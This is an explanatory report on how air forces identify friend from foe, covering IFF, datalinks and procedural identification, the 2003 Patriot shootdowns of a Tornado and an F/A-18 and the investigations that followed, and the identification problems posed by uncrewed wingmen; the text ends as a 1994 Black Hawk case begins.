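# Friendly fire and the identification of friends in teams of crewed and uncrewed combat aircraft

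## How air forces tell friends from enemies, and where uncrewed wingmen fit

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is a force's mistaken attack on its own or allied people or equipment. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) reviewed past incidents for the US Congress and found that in almost every case people had deliberately fired at something they had misidentified. Faulty weapons account for very little friendly fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. The office did not think this meant friendly fire was worse than in earlier wars, because total losses were unusually low and friendly fire in earlier wars had been undercounted.

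On 6 December 2026, the Pentagon dropped the term "friendly fire". *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) reports that its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced the department would instead say "incorrect targeting" when friendly units engage US or allied forces. Two days earlier, a US F-16 had gone down in the Middle East after what the US military described as incorrect targeting by another American aircraft, according to The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026). In ordinary English, the new phrase could also describe bombing the wrong warehouse, but Parnell's definition gives it much the same scope as the old one. Existing doctrine and research use the older term.

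Preventing friendly fire in the air depends on combat identification, the process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) requires a characterisation accurate enough "to support an engagement decision", a standard that is lower than certainty and varies with the situation. A 2023 edition has replaced the manual, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records a one-word change to the definition. *Counterair Operations* (U.S. Air Force, 2019) distinguishes three levels of identification: an aircraft's allegiance, its type and its intent.

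### From radar contact to permission to fire

Suppose a ground radar detects an aircraft heading towards an air base. The air defence system opens a track, a running record of the aircraft's position, motion and assigned identity that lasts for as long as sensors can follow it. The identity is "unknown" at first.

In the Joint Chiefs' scheme, the joint force commander delegates identification authority, normally to a tactical unit that can identify aircraft in real time. The unit uses an "ID matrix", a logic tree that sorts tracks into friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown. If a track is not identified as friendly, a commander with commit authority may order preparations to engage it, such as turning a fighter to intercept or having a missile battery track the aircraft as a target. Firing requires engagement authority, and the Joint Chiefs treat the decision to engage as separate even where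 a single unit holds both powers.

Air defence units also work under a weapons control status, which sets the default rule for when they may fire. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A change of status can therefore make an unidentified track a permitted target even when nobody has learned anything new about it.

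### The radio question and the coded reply

The quickest way to identify the aircraft is with identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar's, transmits a coded radio signal towards the aircraft. If the aircraft carries a working transponder with the right codes, the transponder sends a coded reply, and the air defence system marks the radar return in that direction as friendly. IFF is the best-known form of cooperative identification, which depends on the friend's own equipment to reply or report.

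Using radar to identify friendly aircraft is an idea about as old as radar itself. In 1937, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, British engineers ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off, so that the radar echo pulsed in a recognisable pattern. This worked well for one aircraft at a time, but the echoes from a group would have been indecipherable, and the Royal Air Force never adopted it. Wartime designers turned to transponders that transmitted their own reply, and from 1941 they gave the question and reply a separate frequency from the radar's. The later Mark XII system added an encrypted question and reply, Mode 4, to the unencrypted modes that military aircraft share with civil air traffic control.

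Encryption makes a valid reply strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft needs the current keys to produce one, so an enemy is very unlikely to do so by accident, and the system is designed to prevent an enemy from doing so deliberately. Some doubt remains because the system has to match each reply to the right radar return, which is harder when several aircraft fly close together.

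An aircraft that does not reply to an IFF interrogation may still be friendly or civilian. Its transponder may have failed, hold out-of-date keys, or use an older mode than the interrogator does. An airliner has no military keys at all. The crew may also have switched the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in the Vietnam War they turned off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that an interrogation from either side would trigger a reply and give them away. Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023), which draws on information from the manufacturer, describes crews who still limit their transmissions to stay hidden and so become harder for allies to identify.

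IFF can therefore identify friends but not enemies, because an aircraft that fails to answer may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a problem. How much suspicion a silent aircraft deserves depends on how common each of these is. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly. A missing reply is then a poor reason to shoot.

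### What Mode 5 changed

Mode 5 is the encrypted mode that the United States and its allies have introduced to replace Mode 4. According to the trade magazine Armada International, it is meant to overcome limits in both performance and security. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, part of the fiscal year 2014 review by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists encryption certified by the National Security Agency, more modern signal processing, and a random delay that keeps the replies of closely spaced aircraft from overlapping. Mode 5 also has a "lethal interrogation" format, which a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon as a final attempt to get a valid reply. It is meant to work even if the target's transponder is in standby, but it cannot help a friend whose transponder is broken or who never had one.

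Some of the trouble in fielding Mode 5 arose when systems that worked well enough separately had to work together. In a joint test off the US East Coast in June 2013, US and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, and the test office found that many transponders and interrogators from different makers worked together. Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence missile, and the Navy's Aegis warships did less well and needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation. The Aegis system at first could not come online because the published procedure for starting its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong. Some command systems also could not pass a Mode 5 identity over Link 16, the main allied datalink, because the services had implemented the message standard inconsistently, so a friendly aircraft that answered correctly could still appear as unidentified on another unit's screen.

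The services then planned to declare full capability in fiscal year 2020. As of December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor NATO appears to have published a count of the aircraft that can answer in Mode 5, and the public evidence is piecemeal. NATO has made the upgrade mandatory. In Britain, DE&S's *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire*, an undated announcement from the defence ministry's procurement arm, gives a cost of £260 million for more than 400 aircraft, ships, vehicles and radars of 31 types, and says that without Mode 5 British forces could not join coalition operations overseas. Italy's procedure for certifying Mode 5 equipment under NATO policy, DAAA's *AER(EP).P-18* (2025), dates only from February 2025. Some short-range weapons still lack IFF of any kind. Army Recognition's *NATO Awards ASELSAN Contract...* (2026) reports that a NATO agency signed a three-year agreement with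 a Turkish firm in January 2026 for interrogators for shoulder-fired missiles. We therefore cannot assume that everyone who might shoot at a friendly aircraft can interrogate it first.

### Identity from other sources

Friendly aircraft can also identify themselves without being asked. Aircraft on a tactical datalink, a secure radio network such as Link 16, transmit their positions and identities, and an air defence battery can match those reports against its radar returns. This too is cooperative identification. It fails if the aircraft's radio fails, and the reports will not match the radar returns unless the aircraft's navigation and the battery's tracking are both accurate.

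A datalink also carries identifications made by other units. When a radar aircraft labels a track hostile, units across the network can receive the label, usually without the evidence behind it. The Office of Technology Assessment called this indirect identification and compared it to artillery, where gun crews accept a forward observer's word because they cannot check it. Sharing is still valuable because a distant radar may have detected the aircraft taking off. The U.S. Air Force wants platforms to share identities in near real time without depending on a single node to relay them.

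Non-cooperative identification uses sensor observations and needs no help from the aircraft. Unlike IFF, it can identify an enemy. One method recognises the engine from radar waves that enter a jet intake and bounce off the spinning blades. The blades' motion shifts the waves' frequency slightly, in a pattern characteristic of the engine type. But different types of aircraft may share an engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. Engines can also vary within one type of aircraft, and F-16s have flown with engines from two makers.

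A finer method uses very short radar pulses. An ordinary pulse lasts about a microsecond and travels about 300 metres in that time, so a fighter shows up as a blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds could separate the reflecting surfaces of the airframe, and software could compare the result with a catalogue of known aircraft. This high-resolution radar was still in development when the Office of Technology Assessment described it in 1993, but the office identified a general difficulty with the method, which is that the catalogue must cover every aircraft from every angle and with different loads under the wings. Identifying the type of aircraft also does not establish whose side it is on, since Iraq and France flew French-made aircraft on opposite sides of the Gulf War.

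Procedural identification relies on plans. An airspace control order sets out routes, heights, times and zones, and a crew presumes an aircraft friendly as long as it keeps to them. If it strays and nothing else identifies it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow it to be presumed hostile. Planners also keep all friendly aircraft out of missile engagement zones, so that missile crews can treat anything inside as an enemy. The weakness is that a friendly aircraft with a navigation fault or battle damage can break the rules too. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly aircraft violated US Army air defence areas many times. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the absence of ground-to-air friendly fire to Patriot batteries being on permanent weapons hold against aircraft. As a result, Patriot contributed essentially nothing to defence against aircraft in that war.

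The remaining method is recognition by eye, but many weapons reach much further than anyone can recognise an aircraft, and trained observers make mistakes under pressure even at close range. Crews of visually aimed weapons often cannot tell where the airspace boundaries are, so the Joint Chiefs advise planners to route friendly corridors out of range of units that depend on sight alone.

The benefits of these sources largely overlap. The Office of Technology Assessment imagined one group claiming that better knowledge of where everyone is would prevent 75 percent of friendly fire, and another claiming the same for better IFF. Both could be right, because the two improvements would prevent many of the same errors. In one computer simulation of land combat that the office cites, either perfect tactical knowledge or perfect IFF was enough to eliminate friendly fire.

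### "Unknown" and "hostile"

An aircraft is "unknown" when the evidence does not identify it, and "hostile" when someone classifies it that way under rules that can differ between defenders. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, also specify what to assume about an unidentified aircraft.

The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted the defence of an aircraft carrier with the defence of a wide area. A carrier is a single, extremely valuable target that one attacker can disable, so during hostilities its defenders assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly or at least harmless. They mainly need a reliable way to recognise friends, which IFF supplies. Fighters that defend a wide area have other defences behind them, so letting an enemy past does less harm, while shooting down a friend is just as harmful. They therefore assume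 that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have positive evidence against it, but they lack a way to recognise enemies.

A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is therefore in much greater danger near the carrier than over the wide area, even though the evidence about it is the same. Commanders can also change the threshold. The Joint Chiefs accept that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles may have to rely on weaker identification, and run a higher risk of friendly fire, so that no attacker gets through. Air defence gunners also adjust the threshold without being taught to. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

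### Uncrewed wingmen as target, shooter and sensor

An uncrewed wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft built to fly with crewed ones. Anderson (2025), in *The Missing Pieces of NATO’s Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, places such aircraft in a wider class that can carry out human commands without an operator continuously at the controls. Mission autonomy software turns these commands, which may be specific or quite general, into tactical actions.

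To avoid friendly fire, an uncrewed wingman must answer IFF, appear on the datalink and keep to its routes like any other aircraft, but it has no pilot to notice a dead transponder or explain a wrong turn over the radio. Larger uncrewed aircraft can carry the equipment, and Britain has tried Mode 5 on its Watchkeeper reconnaissance drone. Many small drones carry no IFF and look similar or identical to enemy ones, so the Joint Chiefs rely on procedural control for them. They also want planners to lay out routes in advance for uncrewed aircraft that return on their own. Non-cooperative systems won't be able to identify a new wingman by its shape or radar signature until someone adds it to their catalogues.

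Air defenders may apply the identity of one track to other aircraft that seem to be operating with it, a practice informally called "guilt by association". This could protect a wingman whose transponder has failed, provided it stays near an identified friend, but it could also cause a wingman chasing an enemy to be identified as hostile. A datalink may show a formation as a single track, labelled with the number of aircraft, but only while they hold a consistent spacing, speed and course. Wingmen that leave to scout or attack would therefore need their own tracks and identities.

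In its second role, as shooter, the wingman carries the weapon, and either it or the person directing it must correctly identify the aircraft ahead.

An unarmed wingman used as a sensor can also contribute to friendly fire. Anderson describes an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that finds a target and notifies the pilot of a crewed fighter, who then sends a nearby uncrewed combat aircraft to attack. His example concerns targets in defended territory, but the same chain could pass on the identity of an aircraft. This is indirect identification with an extra link, because the pilot may never see the target and the aircraft that fires may have only the reconnaissance drone's report. If that report is wrong, the pilot and the combat aircraft can both follow procedure and still hit a friend.

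### Who decides, the human or the machine

Writers on uncrewed aircraft often confuse three ways of controlling them. Under remote control, a person flies the aircraft and fires its weapons over a radio link. Under human approval of each shot, the aircraft flies itself and may search for, track and propose targets, but a person must authorise every attack. Under machine selection of targets, people set the mission, the area and the kinds of target in advance, and the software picks the particular object and attacks it without further approval.

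According to Anderson, most of the literature concerns systems in which a person approves each attack, and he argues that NATO must prepare for the step beyond this. He calls that person a "human on the loop", but other writers use "in the loop" for someone who approves attacks and "on the loop" for someone who only supervises and can intervene, so the labels don't reliably show what an aircraft does. He also notes that existing rules of engagement already contain measurable limits, such as geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets and safe-distance charts, which engineers could build into software and test. Other parts of the rules look much harder to convert. For example, the Joint Chiefs let a unit defend itself against "demonstrated hostile intent", and it is unclear what measurement would establish such intent.

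Deciding whether to shoot is also separate from deciding whether a target is hostile. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can already assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept this as a way to save work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to mistaken identification and friendly fire. A person may have full authority to approve or refuse every shot a wingman proposes, yet receive each target after software has already labeled it "hostile". The value of that person's approval then depends on whether they have enough time and any independent evidence to question the label.

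## What investigators found about the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the F-16.

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its task was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range kind that Iraq was firing at Kuwait. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told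 UPI (2003) that he wanted to know why the batteries were targeting aircraft at all. Investigators later found that in both shootdowns the crews thought they were firing at a missile, and an order not to engage aircraft does not protect an aircraft that the software has labelled a missile.

### The Tornado, labelled an anti-radiation missile

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on 23 March local time (still 22 March in Britain, the date most accounts use). Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 of its IFF before the engines started, and on the way home the aircrew had checked that the IFF switches were in the right positions.

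As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew near the border was watching for ballistic missiles. The Patriot software classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight towards them. The battery interrogated the track and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that the crew had up to 50 tracks to monitor and that the battery had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

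The software recognised anti-radiation missiles mainly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

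The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the software's criteria, so it gave the crew no separate evidence that the label was right. Because a real missile would not have replied either, the missing reply also gave them no reason to doubt the label.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, most likely a power supply failure. Some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. The board ruled out the navigator having switched the IFF off. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered an interrogation at any point in the flight.

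The battery could also have interrogated the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. The ministry did not explain how Mode 1 would have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

Other units might have corrected the mistake, but the battery had little contact with them. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also suspected that the poor connection was partly why the battery had not received the Mode 1 codes.

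The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The ministry says about one minute, but the psychologist Hawley (2007) says less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The two figures may cover different periods, such as the whole flight towards the battery and the final decision to launch, but neither source explains its figure.

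The board believed that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would probably have reclassified it once its flight path changed. According to UPI, military analysts presented a simulation in 1995 in which Patriot crews waited 60 seconds before firing at aircraft that had left their expected routes. Friendly fire fell by 86 percent and no additional hostile aircraft got through, because the friendly aircraft soon returned to their routes and the hostile ones did not. But crews cannot wait that long if they expect a missile to hit them within a minute.

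### Where the British and American accounts differ

British and US officials both published their findings about the Tornado on 14 May 2004. Their investigators had shared evidence and agreed that the aircraft's transponder had failed, and that the Patriot crew had followed its rules and fired in what the crew believed was self-defence.

The American and British investigations gave different weight to the transponder failure. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it listed the fault as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned Patriot: its classification criteria,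 its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, its isolated operation, and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to stop the system from classing a friendly aircraft without working IFF as a missile.

The British explanation is more complete. Transponders fail, and a force that flies thousands of sorties must expect that some of its aircraft will not answer. Central Command explained why this aircraft did not answer, but not why failing to answer was enough to get it shot down. But the difference may partly reflect what each side chose to publish. Central Command issued a short news release, and the US Army's own investigators harshly criticised Patriot training in reports that remain secret.

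The two sides' accounts also leave some doubt about the Tornado's route. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (July 2003) relayed a report that the aircraft had failed to re-enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British board found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to the base. It attributed the routing problem to the planners, who might have chosen another route if they had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and range. The crew had a procedure for flying without IFF, but could not use it because they did not know that theirs had failed.

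### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and injured no one, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. (Some later reports date the incident to 25 March, but Central Command announced it on that Tuesday and said that it had happened on the Monday.)

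Identification failed in both directions. The battery had locked on to a friendly aircraft, and according to the Defense Science Board, the pilot who attacked it believed it was an enemy missile system. Coyle suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft, but not that it was a Patriot, and he thought the pilot had done the right thing. Ordinary IFF would not have helped the pilot, because it lets a battery check whether an aircraft is friendly but gives an aircraft no way to check a ground radar.

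Much less is public about why the battery locked on. UPI, citing the Washington Post, reported that the crew had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the battery in automatic mode. If that is right, nobody was at the controls to check what it was tracking. Neither the Army nor Central Command appears to have published whether the battery interrogated the F-16, what reply it got or how the software classified the aircraft.

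Other pilots had similar scares that did not end in shooting. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that Patriot radars locked on to more than a few allied aircraft and that the aircrews made frantic calls to radar planes to get the batteries to stop.

### The F/A-18, labelled a ballistic missile

Soon after the Tornado shootdown, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, said the Americans had changed the Patriot rules of engagement and assured crews there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala.

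Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its investigation. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported that one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence command centre, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected an apparent missile, and its crew concluded that it was aimed at them and the troops they were defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. Two interceptors then destroyed the aircraft and killed White.

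Agreement between several observers is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The two batteries and the command centre all relied on Patriot radars and software, and the operators also knew what the others had reported.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the order that led to the launch was based on a misunderstanding. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first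 launcher to become ready fired. In Hawley's account, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

The standby rule was meant to add a human decision before each launch, but it turned a routine preparation into the decision to fire, without the person who gave the order realising it. Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is consistent with this but much vaguer. It states that the command centre ordered the battery to launch status and that someone violated the procedures for doing so.

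An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

#### Was there a missile track where no missile was?

Central Command did not explain how the operators came to mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley instead writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and that the software never mislabelled the F/A-18. In his account, the interceptor, a PAC-3 designed to hit its target directly, switched on its radar seeker as it neared the predicted position, detected no missile there and homed in on White's aircraft nearby.

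If the software mislabelled White's aircraft, a valid IFF reply or a better reading of its speed might have corrected the label. If the track was false, there was no aircraft there to interrogate, and White could have been shot down even with a perfectly working transponder. It is unclear which account is right. Hawley had read the investigators' secret reports, but in 2007 he himself described the F/A-18 as "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported that Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, also suspected interference. He proposed that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals, created false targets and matched them to real aircraft. The Army has not publicly confirmed this.

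It is also not public whether White's transponder was working. The Navy generally requires a successful Mode 4 check before each flight from a carrier, according to UPI. White's father, Dennis White, pointed out that his son was flying with his squadron commander, whose aircraft also carried IFF. He argued that either both transponders had failed or the Army had failed to identify aircraft that were answering. A false track is another possibility.

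There is better evidence that false tracks were common. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that a Dallas television crew living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion repeatedly saw false missiles appear on the screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the journalists that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but nobody had warned the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that Patriot units in different countries did not share what they knew about such anomalies.

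Riggs also drew on unnamed Army sources for events after the journalists had left. According to them, the track that led to White's death differed from all earlier false ones because it showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. An operator could have pressed a key to check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles further south, officers at another battery saw the label on the second F/A-18 change from "unknown" to ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot White down showed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

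If these sources are right, the same type of equipment produced the same kind of false label several times within two days, and the outcome depended on how much time the crew had and how much it trusted the screen. This is hard to check because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

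Between August 2003 and June 2004, the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is secret, but a short summary is public. The board considered the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, since Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and destroyed at least eight. It was more cautious about the friendly fire, writing that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong, but it identified three shortfalls.

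One problem was Mode 4, which "performed very poorly". The board was not surprised, because many training exercises had shown the same thing. It said it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. The board published no failure rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the trouble came from transponders, interrogators, codes or procedures.

Earlier exercises had shown how much Patriot depended on IFF. In the 1988 Green Flag exercise, the organisers jammed IFF and radio, and Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly fighters that strayed into missile zones half the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6 percent. These figures come from a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major, as described by UPI. In 1993 another test put many aircraft and air defences in the same airspace, and the National Research Council later called the level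 of simulated friendly fire unacceptably high.

The board also found that air defence systems shared far too little data. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes lacked the communication links, the means of matching tracks and the overall design needed to share information, though military planners tended to assume that they routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. The board wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and in Iraq even that was sometimes weak, as it was for the battery that shot down the Tornado.

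The remaining shortfall was how Patriot worked with its crew. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that such a design would be necessary against heavy missile attacks, when people could not keep up. But over 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or about 4,600 friendly sorties for each missile. The board gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1.

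There were also many chances for error. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries and four allies another 22, which the board rounded to 60. If each sortie had come within view of each battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. The real number is unknown, but the board put the possible encounters in the millions to explain how even very unlikely failures could lead to friendly fire. In its summary, it recommended fixing Mode 4, adding safe return corridors, improving the shared picture of the airspace and giving operators more control. It did not say that too many batteries had been sent, although MIT Technology Review read the board's point as that criticism.

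### Two engagements out of eleven

Later writers often repeat a figure from Hawley's report for the Army Research Laboratory, that 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war were friendly fire. The figure is correct, since two of the 11 engagements by US units (18.2 percent) were against the Tornado and the F/A-18. The other nine were against ballistic missiles.

Of the targets that US Patriot units fired at, 18 percent were friendly aircraft. This does not mean that Patriot mistook 18 percent of friendly aircraft for enemies. It shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition sorties. Neither figure includes the F-16, because the battery never launched a missile at it.

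Neither figure is a false-hostile rate, the share of friendly aircraft that an identification process labels hostile. Calculating that rate would require a count of the times Patriot labeled a friendly aircraft hostile and the crew did not fire. Nobody has published such a count, and the accounts of false tracks suggest it would be much higher than two. The 18 percent is also based on only 11 engagements, so one shootdown more or fewer would have changed it considerably.

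### What the Army Research Laboratory found about the crews

Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence commander at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory to look into the shootdowns because he was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable, not to have another reconstruction of what each operator had done. Hawley and colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and work.

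Hawley traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. As engineers automated more of Patriot, the operators' job changed from controlling the system to supervising it. But the designers paid little attention to which tasks this left for people, whether people could do those tasks, or how to prepare people for them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct this, and operator training did not cover it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

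The Army's inquiry board criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" instead of judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and battalion command centres. Patriot units had a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The British board described the training of the crew that shot down the Tornado in almost the same words. It considered the crew fully trained, but said the training covered generic threats and not the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

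Hawley believes the operators deserve little of the blame, because they did what their training and commanders encouraged. He calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", even if someone at the controls can stop it. He also doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens and then stepping in correctly within seconds.

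Hawley is not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about this kind of failure in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. His explanation also relies on documents and interviews from after the event, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. Others put more emphasis on the machine. Coyle believed that the software was Patriot's main weakness, and training would not have stopped false tracks from appearing. But the explanations are compatible, since a software error led to a shootdown only when no one questioned it in time. The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion as Hawley, and also called for more operator control and for training with confusing scenarios and surprises.

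### What changed afterwards

The most immediate change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the US Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles after the order. The Air Force still held authority over all Patriot engagements when Hawley was writing in 2017.

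The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, to catch any transponder that had worked on the ground but failed in the air. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations, and the RAF planned to fit all its Tornado GR4s with new IFF equipment by mid-2007, according to FlightGlobal.

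The US Army changed Patriot's software and tried out a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which was meant to give more people a fuller view of the airspace before a unit fired. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army was implicitly accepting that it was no longer workable to have "two people inside a van" run engagements. In 2006 it tested the software and the command post together. Hawley, whose team took part, wrote that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as lost connections and wrongly matched tracks, were "still all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the required standard before the test, which made it hard to tell whether the new equipment or the training was at fault. Even so, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance.

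By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of decisions to fire, and instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the software's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

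## Shootdowns by fighters and warships from 1994 to 2026

Patriot was an unusual weapon in 2003 because it was largely automatic, was meant that year for use against missiles, and had crews whom the Army had taught to trust it. If those features explain the shootdowns, other forces could treat them as a problem specific to Patriot. Four other cases, in which aircraft, a warship and an ally's air defences fired, provide a partial test of that explanation. The test is limited because little more than short official statements is available so far on the two cases from 2026.

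### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and the helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected the Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The Air Force investigated the shootdown. The GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed more than 160 people for its review of that investigation, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

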